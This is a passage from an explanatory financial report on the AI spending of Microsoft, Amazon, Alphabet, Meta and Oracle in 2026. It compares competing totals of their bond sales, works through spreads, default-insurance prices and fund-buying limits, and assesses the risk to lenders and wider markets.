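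Part of the drain on cash should be temporary. Alphabet has begun to sell complete systems based on its own AI chips, called TPUs, and has to build them before customers pay. Ashkenazi said in July that this would reduce operating cash flow and that most of the revenue would arrive in 2027. Alphabet's inventory grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion at the end of September. Alphabet counts chips it builds for customers as inventory and chips it installs in its own data centres as capex, but both reduce free cash flow.

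Borrowing in the fourth quarter will be harder to explain by timing. Alphabet has to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion to land within its capex forecast, and its operating cash flow would have to rise by half from the third quarter to cover even the lower figure. In July, FactSet expected Alphabet and Microsoft to be the only two of the five companies with clearly positive free cash flow in their 2026 financial years. Alphabet's was −$4.8 billion after nine months.

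The group probably did worse than expected in the third quarter as well. Wood's October note gave a forecast of −$13 billion in free cash flow for the four companies. Alphabet and Amazon alone came to −$44 billion, so Microsoft and Meta would have had to generate about $31 billion between them to meet it. Nearly all of that would have had to come from Microsoft, because FactSet expected Meta's free cash flow for the year to be close to zero or negative.

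Microsoft's free cash flow looks stronger partly because it relies more than the others on finance leases. In a finance lease, a company rents an asset on terms so close to a purchase that it records the asset as its own. It pays over several years, and most of each payment counts as debt repayment, so free cash flow mostly excludes the cost of the equipment. FactSet notes that Microsoft's capex guidance includes these leases, so subtracting that guidance from its operating cash flow would give a much lower number than its reported free cash flow.

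Microsoft had the highest credit rating and the least apparent need to borrow, and it stayed out of the bond sales of autumn 2025. But it joined Oracle, Meta and Alphabet in selling bonds between 29 October and 5 November 2026. The four raised $50 billion plus €15 billion in those eight days, by Moltzen's count.

Meta had raised its 2026 capex guidance to $125–145 billion before the July results. Unlike the other companies, it had no established cloud business to rent out what it built, and its data centres mainly served its own products. In July, press reports suggested that it planned to sell spare computing capacity to other companies. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, called a cloud business "definitely on the table". Selling capacity would bring in cash sooner, but FactSet points out that it would also suggest Meta was building more than it needed.

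Oracle, which needs outside money to fulfil its contracts, raised $5 billion by selling shares in the year to May 2026, on top of its $43 billion of debt. It planned to raise about $40 billion the following year, half of it through debt.

### Capex plans keep rising

The longer-term need for debt depends on whether capex soon levels off. The capex estimates in Wood's notes rose in the second half of 2026. In under four months, analysts added $170 billion to the four companies' expected spending for 2027 alone.

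Spending estimates for all five companies also rose over a longer period. According to Goldman Sachs, analysts expected them at the start of 2026 to spend $1.14 trillion in 2026 and 2027 combined, and by September expected $1.89 trillion. The bank's own forecast for 2027 was $1.2 trillion, compared with an average forecast of $1.1 trillion, the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 reported in *高盛料明年超大规模云服务商AI资本支出增长逾50%至1.2万亿美元* (2026).

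Some of the increase in capex pays for higher prices rather than more computing power. FactSet singles out memory chips, which are in short supply. The increase is therefore a weaker sign of growing ambition, but companies still need cash to cover the higher cost of servers.

FactSet estimates that processors and servers will make up about 60% of capex in 2026, up from 43% in 2022. Companies replace this equipment every few years, while a building lasts for decades. Borrowing works well when a few years of heavy construction are followed by many years of income. But if a growing share of capex goes to equipment that wears out or becomes obsolete, spending will fall less once the buildings are finished, and the companies may need outside money for longer.

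Alphabet's capex could far exceed its operating cash flow. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) puts the company's expected capex for 2027 at $300 billion. Its operating cash flow in the year to September 2026 was about $180 billion. Alphabet would have to increase that by two thirds to pay for the capex without outside money or savings. If operating cash flow stayed the same, the shortfall would be $120 billion, about half of the cash and securities Alphabet held in June.

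## What does the $194 billion of debt include?

The figure covers bonds that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle sold from January through 7 July 2026. A Reuters analysis of LSEG data put these sales at about $194 billion, compared with roughly $108 billion in all of 2025 (Murugaboopathy, 2026). Goldman Sachs also got about $194 billion for hyperscalers as of 9 July, using Dealogic data. Its chart, reprinted in the investment commentary *Watching Hyperscaler debt*, counts bonds in all currencies.

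ANI doesn't report where Wood found the number. He later used the same $108 billion for 2025, so he probably relied on one of these counts or a similar one. The total was about two weeks old when his note came out.

The $194 billion includes every bond the companies sold, whatever they did with the money. Borrowers this large rarely tie a bond to a particular project. When Microsoft sold bonds in October, for example, it listed working capital, capex, share buybacks, acquisitions and debt repayment as possible uses, according to ServerNews' *Четыре крупнейших гиперскейлера займут ещё $131 млрд на развитие ИИ-инфраструктуры* (2026), a Russian report. The total excludes bank loans and the debt of separate companies that build data centres for hyperscalers to rent.

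### Microsoft is not in the total, but Oracle is

The $194 billion includes borrowing by Oracle but none by Microsoft. A reader would naturally conclude the opposite, because ANI's summary of the July note names Microsoft, Amazon and Meta as companies that rely on debt for AI, while *AI Investment Boom Faces Rising Credit Risks* mentions Oracle only in connection with customer contracts.

Microsoft sold no bonds in 2026 until 29 October, when it raised $25 billion. The company confirmed the sale in a regulatory filing. *Microsoft expects to raise $25 billion in US bond sale, source says* (Azhar, 2026) describes it as Microsoft's first in the US investment-grade market for more than nine years. The previous sales, in August 2016 and January 2017, helped pay for the purchase of LinkedIn, according to *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans* (Atkins, 2026).

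Microsoft had sold no debt by July, so $194 billion is also the total for all five hyperscalers. That total includes $25 billion sold by Oracle, which is not in Wood's capex estimates. The four companies in those estimates, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, had sold about $169 billion.

Oracle also helps to explain why Wood's figure rose from $144 billion in early July, for the four companies' bond sales, to $194 billion about three weeks later. Oracle accounts for half of the $50 billion difference, and the other half matches a $25 billion sale by Amazon in July. His two totals for 2025, $83 billion and $108 billion, also differ by $25 billion, presumably because only the second includes Oracle.

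Meta had also sold $25 billion. Alphabet borrowed $56 billion in the first half of the year, which leaves roughly $88 billion for Amazon. Most of that came from two sales in dollars, $37 billion in March and the $25 billion in July.

### A third of it came from outside the US market

Vanguard counts $132 billion of bonds issued by the five companies from January through July, according to Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers*. That figure almost certainly leaves out foreign sales, because Vanguard's 2025 total of $93.3 billion matches the one Atkins gives for the US market alone. The remaining $62 billion or so of the $194 billion would then be bonds in other currencies. The same subtraction for 2025 gives about $15 billion, so the foreign share rose from a seventh to a third.

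TrendForce's *AI Capital Expenditure Floods the Bond Market* (2026) explains that Alphabet and Amazon borrow in euros, pounds, yen, Canadian dollars and Swiss francs to reach more investors and ease some pressure on the dollar market. Amazon's C$14 billion bond sale in June set a record for corporate bonds in Canada.

### Why other totals from July differ

TrendForce gives a total of $244 billion for 9 July because it adds Nvidia and SpaceX to the four companies in the Reuters count. Nvidia and SpaceX had each sold $25 billion of debt, and without them TrendForce's total is also $194 billion.

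S&P's count of $225 billion covers hyperscalers and "related entities" such as Nvidia, according to Ma (2026) in *After a nearly 1,000% surge, the AI debt orgy can’t last forever*. Adding Nvidia's $25 billion to the $194 billion gives $219 billion, so S&P must also include about $6 billion from other borrowers or use slightly different dates. The surge in Ma's headline is from the first half of 2025, before the wave of large bond sales began, to the first half of 2026.

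Another S&P figure, $302 billion, includes new shares. Alphabet's June share sale probably accounts for most of the gap between that figure and the $194 billion. Counting all $84.75 billion of that sale still leaves about $23 billion, some of which may be shares sold by Oracle. Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* reports the $302 billion figure and Goldman's much wider count of $489 billion, which includes bonds and loans from AI-related borrowers of all kinds worldwide.

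| Total ($ billion) | Compiled by | Companies | What it counts | Up to (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 | Vanguard, via Chief Investment Officer | The five | Bonds, apparently US market only | 31 July |
| 144 | Wood | The four | Bonds, currencies not stated | Early July |
| 194 | Reuters, via Murugaboopathy | Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle | Bonds, currencies not stated | 7 July |
| 194 | Goldman Sachs, via *Watching Hyperscaler debt* | Hyperscalers | Bonds, all currencies | 9 July |
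| 225 | S&P, via Ma | Hyperscalers and related companies, including Nvidia | Bonds, currencies not stated | July |
| 244 | TrendForce | Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle, Nvidia, SpaceX | Bonds worldwide | 9 July |
| 302 | S&P, via Axios | The five | Bonds and shares, currencies not stated | 22 July |
| 489 | Goldman Sachs, via Axios | All AI-related borrowers | Bonds and loans worldwide | July |

### Bond sales and total debt

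All the debt figures in the table are gross issuance, which is all the debt the companies sold in the period. Net issuance subtracts the debt they repaid in the same period, and debt outstanding is what they owe on a given day. If a company sells $10 billion of bonds and uses the money to repay $10 billion of old ones, its gross issuance is $10 billion and its net issuance is zero. It owes as much as before, and only debt outstanding shows how much that is.

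For now, the hyperscalers' gross and net issuance are close because they have few old bonds to repay. Moltzen lists about $15 billion of bonds that Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Alphabet must repay in 2027. Gross sales will become a less accurate measure of new borrowing once the bonds issued in 2025 and 2026 start to mature.

Estimates of debt outstanding vary even more than the sales totals:

- **Over $360 billion** is the investment firm Sage Advisory's estimate of the hyperscalers' dollar debt in July, which Murugaboopathy quotes. It had more than doubled since September 2025.
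- **$576 billion** is J.P. Morgan's count of bonds from 31 AI and data-centre borrowers, according to ANI's *Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI* (2026).
- **About $700 billion** follows from TrendForce's statement that the five companies added some $350 billion of debt in five years and thereby roughly doubled the total.
- **$1.35 trillion** is the debt on the five companies' balance sheets according to the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, which Ma cites. That is nearly twice the figure implied by TrendForce, so Nikkei may include other liabilities.

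There is less dispute about how much the debt has grown. In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Brill (2026) puts the rise in hyperscalers' debt since the end of 2024 at $365 billion. Brill manages investment-grade bond funds at Invesco, which may own some of this debt. The companies sold only about $337 billion of bonds between January 2025 and October 2026, so they probably borrowed in other ways too.

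### Are hyperscalers the largest issuer?

Wood's claim that hyperscalers had become the largest issuer in the US investment-grade market depends on treating several companies as one issuer. It also includes about $62 billion of bonds that the companies appear to have sold outside that market.

Vanguard puts the five companies' share of US investment-grade bond sales at 11% in the first seven months of 2026, up from 6% in 2025. The Goldman chart shows 9% as of 9 July, which presumably covers only the companies' dollar bonds. If it covered the full $194 billion, investment-grade sales would have totaled about $2.2 trillion by that date, more than the $1.9 trillion Brill cites for all US corporate bonds, including junk bonds, through August.

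The claim is more accurate for Amazon alone. By late October Amazon was the largest corporate borrower in the US market and Alphabet the second largest, according to Bloomberg data that Wallstreetcn reported. Amazon was probably already first in July, because it had sold $62 billion of dollar bonds by then and was still first in late October after selling hardly any more.

Banks usually lead this ranking, but financial companies' share of the market had fallen to its lowest in at least ten years. Hyperscalers and data-centre developers together had borrowed more than any industry outside finance. Wood was therefore right that these companies had moved to the top of the market, although the comparison in the press reports is imprecise. Atkins adds that 10 of the 21 largest investment-grade bond sales ever were in 2026, though some of the borrowers, such as Salesforce and Skydance, were not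 hyperscalers.

### The count in December

Brill gives a breakdown by company. He published it on 30 November but still describes Microsoft as the only large hyperscaler that had not borrowed, so his figures must predate the sale of 29 October:

| Company | Dollar bonds ($ billion) | Bonds in other currencies ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 63 | 36 | 99 |
| Alphabet | 45 | 35 | 80 |
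| Meta | 25 | – | 25 |
| Oracle | 25 | – | 25 |
| All four | 158 | 71 | 229 |

The sum is the same $229 billion that Wood reported in October, so the companies had sold only about $35 billion more debt since early July. Alphabet probably sold most of it, judging by its third-quarter borrowing.

Debt sales over the eight days from 29 October then added $50 billion and €15 billion. Microsoft borrowed $25 billion of this. Oracle sold about $10 billion of notes as part of a $20 billion package that also included shares, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026). That leaves about $15 billion and all €15 billion for Meta and Alphabet. Alphabet's euro bonds came to €6 billion, according to ServerNews. Alphabet borrowed another C$6 billion on 19 November.

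At the exchange rate ServerNews uses, €15 billion is about $17 billion, and C$6 billion is roughly $4 billion. In billions of dollars, the five companies' bond sales in 2026 therefore come to:

$$229 + 50 + 17 + 4 = 300$$

EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives a range of $228–296 billion for the same five companies in late November. The low and high ends nearly match the totals before and after the eight days of heavy selling, so the higher figure is the better guide.

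The $599 billion in that headline includes junk bonds, loans and private debt from other AI-related borrowers. 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026) compares it with $226 billion in 2025. Goldman's July report put the 2025 total at $322 billion, so the two counts use different definitions. Subtracting one from the other would therefore not show how much companies borrowed between July and November. The Federal Reserve's measure of debt for advanced computing is higher still, at more than $680 billion by October.

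### The July forecasts and 2027

In July Goldman expected the five companies to sell roughly $250 billion of bonds in 2026. They had already sold $194 billion, which left about $56 billion for the rest of the year. By 19 November they had sold about $106 billion more, nearly twice what Goldman's forecast implied.

S&P's forecast, by contrast, looks too high. It expected its wider group, which includes Nvidia, to reach $400 billion if debt sales continued at the same pace. Adding the $50 billion from Nvidia and SpaceX to the five companies' total gives about $350 billion. Unless S&P's group includes other large borrowers, the group would have to borrow another $50 billion in the last weeks of the year to reach the forecast.

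In July, Goldman forecast that the five companies would sell $400 billion of bonds in 2027, equal to about 35% of their capex. At the time that meant a 60% increase over 2026, but it would be only a third more than actual sales of $300 billion. The forecast may also be out of date. The $300 billion is about 39% of the $777 billion of capex that analysts expected for 2026 in Vanguard's July data. If the companies sold bonds equal to the same share of the $1.2 trillion of capex that Goldman now expects in 2027, they would sell about $460 billion.

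Brill's forecast implies less borrowing than Goldman's. He expects hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to reach a low of about −$200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029, with less need to borrow from 2028 onward. Covering that shortfall and $15 billion of maturing bonds would take about $215 billion, well below the $400 billion of new bonds Goldman forecasts. Goldman's figure makes sense if the companies also borrow for acquisitions, stakes in other firms, dividends or larger reserves, as Alphabet did in the first half of 2026.

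Some of the borrowing in 2027 may not appear in bond totals. Amazon sold no bonds in the rush that began on 29 October, but at about the same time it disclosed a financing arrangement for technology equipment. ServerNews reports that Amazon can draw up to about $80 billion from this arrangement between early 2027 and the third quarter of 2028.

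## Are lenders asking for more, and do they fear default?

Lenders wanted slightly higher yields from the hyperscalers in 2026 than in 2025, and by July they were placing much smaller orders for new bonds. Few of them expected Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet or Meta to default. They worried far more about Oracle, and the price of insuring its debt nearly doubled between late July and early December.

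### Higher yields on new and old bonds

Murugaboopathy measured the change in a Reuters analysis of LSEG data on 29 July. It covers Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle and compares the median (middle) spread on their bonds in 2026 with the median in 2025:

| Length of bond | 2025 (basis points) | 2026 (basis points) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 years | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| 5–7 years | 50 | 60 | 10 |
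| More than 20 years | 108.5 | 118 | 9.5 |

Median spreads rose by about a tenth of a percentage point for bonds of every length. The increase would probably have been larger if the mix of borrowers had stayed the same. Oracle, the weakest borrower of the four, sold about $25 billion of bonds in each period, while the other three together sold far more in 2026 than in 2025. That made the mix safer, which should have lowered the medians.

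Bonds also lost value after the companies sold them. Murugaboopathy found comparable prices for 91 of the four companies' 2026 bonds, and 78 of these yielded more on 28 July than at issue. The median increase was about 22 basis points, though higher US government yields could account for some of it. Bloomberg compared spreads, which measure the yield above that of government bonds, in a report that the financial site Advisor Perspectives republished in mid-July. About 79% of the hyperscaler bonds sold since early 2025 had a wider spread than on their first trading day. Their prices were on average 3.3 points below the issue price, where 100 points is the full amount of the bond. Including interest, their owners were down 1.4%.

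The median new-issue concession rose from 2.25 basis points in 2025 to 12 in 2026, according to Murugaboopathy. But Ware and his co-authors found that Alphabet and Meta had already paid 10 to 15 basis points in autumn 2025. Much of the increase may therefore date from the start of the very large bond sales, before 2026.

The fall in orders was more striking. *Cover ratios for hyperscaler bonds declining* (2026), a note from the investment firm Apollo, reports that orders for hyperscalers' bonds fell from nearly five times the amount on offer in February to less than twice in July. *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt* (Ma, 2026) reports that the ratio for all investment-grade bonds fell by only about half a point over the same months. For comparison, orders in the sample that Hotchkiss and colleagues studied ended at about 3.6 times the amount on offer.

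### Amazon's July sale

Demand was weaker for Amazon's $25 billion bond sale in early July than for its previous dollar sale in March. Investors ordered 1.6 times the amount on offer, down from 3.4 times in March, according to reports compiled by the research platform AlphaSense and cited by Murugaboopathy. Ma gives 2.5 times, down from 3.2. The figures may differ because the sources counted the orders at different times of day.

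Amazon sold $37 billion of dollar bonds in March, so these ratios imply total orders of $118–126 billion then and $40–63 billion in July. Orders fell by half to two thirds, even though Amazon sought a third less money.

The timing made things worse, because the sale surprised investors and came at the start of the summer, when companies usually sell fewer bonds. Amazon had to offer 18 to 21 basis points of extra yield on its longest bonds. Sage Advisory estimated that the sale also widened the spread by about 20 basis points on a 30-year bond Amazon had issued earlier in the year, so investors who had bought that bond took a loss. Bank of America summarized the reaction as "Investors are pushing back."

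### Too many bonds, or fear of default?

Lenders may want more yield because companies are offering more bonds than lenders want to hold, even though lenders consider the bonds safe. Or they may want it because they think the companies have become more likely to default. Either would widen spreads, but their other effects would differ.

If the problem is volume, spreads should widen around each large sale and then partly recover as investors absorb the new bonds. Fear of default would not fade just because sales had paused. Sage told Reuters that each very large deal had pushed spreads wider before they stabilised and narrowed modestly, which fits the volume explanation.

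SpaceX also sold $25 billion of bonds, about two weeks before Amazon. The spread on its 30-year bond had widened by 63 basis points by 17 July, about three times as much as the spread on the Amazon bond, according to the Japanese bank MUFG (2026). SpaceX has negative free cash flow and is building rockets, satellites and AI data centres at once. Both companies borrowed the same amount, so volume alone can't explain the difference, and lenders seem to have charged SpaceX for risk as well.

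CDS prices put a rough upper limit on how much default lenders expected. Traders commonly assume that lenders recover 40% of their money after a default, so someone who sells protection loses the other 60%. A seller who charges 60 basis points a year and only wants to break even must think the yearly chance of default is about:

$$\frac{0.60\%}{0.60} = 1\%$$

Real sellers also want to be paid for taking the risk, so they probably expect fewer defaults than this.

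On 17 July, protection against default by the four hyperscalers other than Oracle cost 48, 57, 57 and 76 basis points, an average of about 60, according to MUFG. Oracle's price of 189 raises the average for all five to 85, so a single figure for "the hyperscalers" can mislead. An index of CDS on investment-grade companies stood at 51, which means lenders were paying slightly more to insure the four than to insure a typical investment-grade company, even though the four have higher credit ratings.

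Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, took this kind of gap as evidence of growing credit risk. He argued in September that banks sell more bonds than any other industry, yet their CDS prices had stayed steady. Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market* quotes his conclusion that "what the market is repricing is hyperscaler credit fundamentals". The comparison doesn't settle the question, because banks have borrowed on a huge scale for years and investors have long since made room for their bonds. If volume matters, prices should move when borrowing rises suddenly, as the hyperscalers' did.

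CDS prices can also rise because lenders buy protection as a routine precaution. Treasury & Risk (2025) reported that banks with construction loans linked to Oracle were doing this in late 2025. A Barclays strategist counted about $9.2 billion of trading in Oracle's CDS in the ten weeks to 5 December 2025, compared with $410 million a year earlier. MUFG adds that investors use Oracle's CDS to hedge against trouble in AI generally, so the price partly reflects worries about other companies.

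Comparing share and bond prices is another way to judge whether investors fear default. When a company is at risk of default, its shares and bonds tend to fall together, because both depend on what the business is worth. The bonds of a very safe company barely react to a fall in its shares. MSCI's *What Has the AI Sell-Off Looked like for Credit?* (2026), published on 30 July, found that bonds reacted much less than shares to the sell-off that followed Alphabet's results. It described default as extremely unlikely at every hyperscaler except Oracle.

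But MSCI also found that spreads had begun to widen when shares fell, at every company in its group except Apple. It called such a strong link unusual for top-rated borrowers and more typical of junk bonds. The link had strengthened only since 21 July, so the finding rests on little more than a week of trading. It also fits either explanation. If a company announces more capex, shareholders expect less free cash flow and bondholders expect more bonds, and both may sell on the same day.

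Fund managers mostly blamed the volume of debt. *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt*, published by Reuters (2026) on 22 September, reports that portfolio managers were worried about how much hyperscalers and other AI-linked companies would borrow and how little warning they would give, not about defaults. Bryn Jones, who runs bond investments at Rathbones, told Bloomberg in July that he was not predicting defaults: "You increase supply and the prices go down." Managers who own the bonds have a reason to sound calm, but Jones and others said this while explaining why they were buying few or none of them.

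For Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, the volume of borrowing is a better explanation than fear of default for most of the widening. But the two causes may not stay separate, because a company that keeps borrowing faster than its income grows will eventually be a riskier borrower, and lenders who expect that will want extra yield today.

### Why a higher yield barely slows the spending

An extra 20 basis points on Amazon's $25 billion sale would cost:

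$$\$25 \text{ billion} \times 0.20\% = \$50 \text{ million a year}$$

Amazon's operations generated that much cash in less than three hours, on average, in the third quarter of 2026.

The same change hurts existing bondholders much more. A bond's duration measures how sensitive its price is to its yield. At a duration of 15, which is realistic for a very long bond, the price falls by roughly 15% for each percentage point that the yield rises. An increase of 20 basis points therefore costs the owner about:

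$$15 \times 0.20\% = 3\%$$

A fund with $1 billion of these bonds would lose $30 million on paper. Long hyperscaler bonds yield a median of 118 basis points more than government bonds, so the loss would wipe out two and a half years of that extra income. A small concession on the next sale can therefore cause a serious loss for investors who bought at the last one, which gives them a reason to wait next time.

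John Queen, a bond manager at Capital Group, doubts that higher yields will restrain the borrowers. If companies expect AI to return 30% to 50% on their investment, he asked in *Chief Investment Officer*, "do they really care about 50 or 100 basis points on their spreads?" In September Goldman Sachs forecast that hyperscalers would sell $420 billion of debt in 2027. Another 100 basis points of interest on all of that debt would cost $4.2 billion a year, about 0.35% of the $1.2 trillion the bank expects the five companies to spend on capex.

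Lenders can limit the spending mainly by choosing how much debt to buy. If investors had wanted only $15 billion of Amazon's bonds in July, Amazon would have had to find $10 billion elsewhere or build less, which would have mattered far more than $50 million of interest. Goldman similarly predicted in July that market saturation and limits on exposure to single companies would constrain borrowers more as bond sales accelerated.

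The hyperscalers had not reached that point by December, although Prime Data Centers, a much smaller company, postponed a bond sale in July. Lenders can also refuse particular kinds of borrowing before they refuse a company altogether. *AI Optimism and Credit Markets?*, an August analysis from Continuum Economics, suggests watching for investors who will buy only a company's short- and medium-term bonds. Brill reports that lenders in data-centre deals have begun to prefer finished projects over ones still under construction, and to want faster repayment, stronger leases and more collateral.

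### From September to December

By September, investors were treating AI-related companies and other borrowers very differently. Alphabet had to offer a large concession in August, according to the bank BNY, while companies outside AI often received far more orders than they needed. Loren Moran, a fund manager at Wellington, told Reuters that recent bonds for pharmaceutical and insurance takeovers had sold with little or no concession. She said investors still had money, but many preferred to lend it to companies outside AI.

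The division had begun a year earlier. Apollo's *Investment grade credit spreads* (2026), a chart from January, shows that even without Oracle, hyperscaler spreads widened from 2025 while those of industrial companies narrowed. By September, Queen had seen bonds from hyperscaler-type companies rated AA or A trade at yields typical of bonds rated BBB or even BB, which is junk.

The widening of 13 to 16 basis points that Wood reported in October was small for companies that had sold so many bonds. Lenders were also still lending, since the hyperscalers found buyers for the large sales that began on 29 October. But by 5 November Wood saw marked increases in spreads and CDS prices, and AI shares fell sharply that month.

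Spreads in the wider bond market hardly moved. Brill put the average investment-grade spread in the high 70s on 30 November, and MUFG put it at 76 basis points in mid-July. If lenders had become afraid of lending to companies in general, or had run short of money, that average should have risen.

Oracle's CDS price moved much further:

| Date | Price (basis points) | Data from | Implied yearly chance of default |
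|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | 139 | S&P Global | 2.3% |
| 17 July 2026 | 189 | Bloomberg | 3.2% |
| 20 July 2026 | 203 | ICE | 3.4% |
| 25 November 2026 | 356 | Not stated | 5.9% |
| 4 December 2026 | 385 | Markit | 6.4% |

The last column uses the same break-even calculation as before, so it overstates what sellers expect. The prices come from different data companies, whose figures can differ by several points on the same day, but the direction is clear. Cooper of Reuters reported the 2025 price, which was then the highest in at least five years. The July peak of 203 comes from 财联社's *AI信贷市场已现“恐慌迹象”？* (2026), a Chinese news report, and Eastmoney's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换（CDS）上涨17个基点至356个基点的历史高位* (2026) gives the November price.

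The December record comes from a Reuters story summarised in BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*. Eastmoney's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换利差升至历史新高* (2026) attributes the same number to Markit. Insuring Oracle's debt against default now cost more than insuring the index of junk-rated companies had in July, when MUFG put that index at 306. Oracle's 2031 bonds yielded 8.47%, although S&P still rated the company investment grade.

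The volume of bonds probably contributed to this, since Oracle had sold about $10 billion of notes a month earlier. But its CDS price rose by 21 basis points on 4 December alone. Its shares fell the same day on reports that OpenAI, for which Oracle is building much of its new capacity, had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20%. Fear of default explains a rise on bad news about a customer's income much better than an excess of bonds does.

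Some investors also feared defaults by companies weaker than Oracle. In mid-October they were buying protection against a default by CoreWeave, a heavily indebted company that rents out AI computing power, according to DiMauro (2026) in *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes*.

### Who owns the bonds, and how much more will they buy?

Insurers and pension funds are natural buyers because they owe money to customers decades from now and want income that lasts as long. *Will hyperscaler debt send Treasury yields up the wall?* (Baird-Remba, 2026) reported in November that both were turning to the technology companies' debt. *Big tech, big debt* (Duquerroy, Furtuna and colleagues, 2026), a European Central Bank (ECB) staff blog post, calculates that hyperscalers accounted for 15% of the growth in euro-area investors' holdings of euro corporate bonds in the year to March 2026.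 Demand from pension funds and insurers was particularly strong.

Index funds have to buy more of a company's bonds when it borrows more, because a bond index usually weights each company in proportion to its debt. Slok (2026), in *How Diversified Is Your Portfolio, Really?*, puts the hyperscalers' share of the US investment-grade index at 2.7% in July 2025 and 4.8% in August 2026. He thinks it could approach 10% by 2030. Alphabet is already the largest non-financial borrower in the sterling high-grade index.

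Many other funds limit how much they hold of any one company. Suppose a $10 billion fund may put at most 3% of its money into a single borrower. It can buy up to $300 million of bonds from Norland Cloud, the invented company from earlier sections. Once it owns that much, it cannot buy more, even at a higher yield, unless the fund grows, Norland repays an old bond, or the fund changes its rule. Demand for a safe company's bonds can therefore run out while investors still have plenty of cash.

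In July, insurers, which are some of the largest buyers, were still far below their maximum exposure to the sector, according to JPMorgan strategists cited by Advisor Perspectives. But fund managers told Reuters in September that the borrowing was making them reconsider their limits.

Investors with room to buy may also wait. If everyone expects hundreds of billions of dollars of new bonds next year, it makes sense to hold out for a higher yield, and spreads widen before the bonds are issued, an effect Duquerroy and colleagues describe. Brill says Invesco is holding cash because it expects hyperscaler bonds to get cheaper, and Queen thinks that even a good deal now may be a better one later. When many large investors wait, a company that needs money immediately has to offer a higher yield, even if nobody thinks it will default.

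### Competition with US government borrowing

Hyperscalers sell their bonds to many of the same investors who lend to the US government. In August the yield on 30-year government bonds reached 5.31%, the highest since 2007. According to Patterson and Mallaby in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that AI companies sell fewer long-term bonds and more medium-term ones. He also announced that the Treasury would buy back some of its long-term bonds.

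Hyperscalers inevitably compete with the government for some bond buyers. A fund that can own both corporate and government bonds may swap government bonds for Meta's to earn a little more, and the government then has to offer a higher yield to attract another buyer. The competition is most direct for investors who want to lend for decades, because hyperscalers sell many 20- and 30-year bonds.

Patterson and Mallaby accept that this may have raised government yields at the margin but think the government's own borrowing raised them far more. Its budget deficit is almost $2 trillion a year, and investors already hold nearly $32 trillion of its marketable debt. By Brill's count, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had sold $158 billion of dollar bonds in 2026, about 8% of one year's deficit. Patterson and Mallaby also blame inflation and unpredictable government policy. Duquerroy and colleagues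 note reports that AI borrowing had pushed up inflation-adjusted long-term US yields, but they found no such effect in the euro area.

Government bond yields probably account for more of the hyperscalers' borrowing costs than their own spreads do. In August, Meta's bond due in 2066 yielded 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points more than 30-year government bonds. The government was paying about 5.3%, so its rate made up roughly three quarters of Meta's total yield, and only a quarter reflected lenders' view of Meta.

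### Could losses spread?

In a Bank of America survey that Patterson and Mallaby cite, almost 40% of fund managers named hyperscaler capex as the most likely source of a panic in the debt market. Their answers compare this risk with others but don't show how likely they thought a panic was, and many of them presumably owned hyperscalers' bonds anyway.

Losses could spread without any default. Rufaro Chiriseri of RBC Wealth Management told Bloomberg that disappointment about AI could hit several bond markets at once because the companies have borrowed in so many currencies. Duquerroy and colleagues write that investors might sell other companies' bonds to make room for very large hyperscaler deals, and that index funds might also have to shift money toward hyperscaler bonds. Unrelated companies would then pay more to borrow. So far, spreads and cover ratios for other borrowers in the euro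 area have stayed stable, although some European companies reportedly avoided selling bonds on the same days as hyperscalers.

In February, Ma's *Fed staff are more worried about stock prices than tech debt* (2026) reported that Federal Reserve economists were not especially concerned about the borrowing. Some policymakers at the Fed's January meeting did mention AI companies' "increased debt financing" as a possible weakness, according to minutes quoted by Fortune (2026). In May the Fed still considered corporate bond spreads low by historical standards, according to Orrick's *Fed releases its semiannual Financial Stability Report* (2026). Low spreads are not entirely reassuring, because they leave lenders little compensation if something goes wrong.

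The Bank of England was more worried. In July it warned that AI companies' debt was becoming more complex and opaque (Taaffe-Maguire, 2026, *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence*). It also thought several weaknesses in the financial system had become more likely to cause trouble at the same time and worsen one another. According to Hedgeweek's *Bank of England warns AI could become a growing source of financial system risk*, a sharp fall in AI valuations could spread to other markets. The Bank still found that the UK financial system had remained resilient.

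Both central banks wrote their reports before lenders' mood changed. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) uses data up to 23 April, and the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) stops at 25 June, about two weeks before Amazon's difficult sale.

Oracle is the most obvious place for losses to start spreading. In July it was the largest borrower outside finance in Bloomberg's index of investment-grade US corporate bonds, according to 财联社. If enough rating agencies cut it to junk, funds that track the index would have to sell its bonds, as would many others that can hold only investment-grade debt. The likely buyers would be specialist junk-bond funds, but their market is much smaller, so they could probably demand a steep discount. Oracle would then have to pay more to raise any money it still needed to finish its data centres.

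## How dependable are the $2.1 trillion of customer contracts?

News about OpenAI, an Oracle customer, unsettled Oracle's lenders on 4 December. Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet also have large contracts with OpenAI or its rival Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Wood estimates that these two AI labs account for about half of the contracted revenue that investors had taken as proof of demand.

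### What RPO records

The US accounting standard for revenue requires companies to disclose their RPO, the contracted revenue they have not yet earned, and to explain when they expect to earn it.

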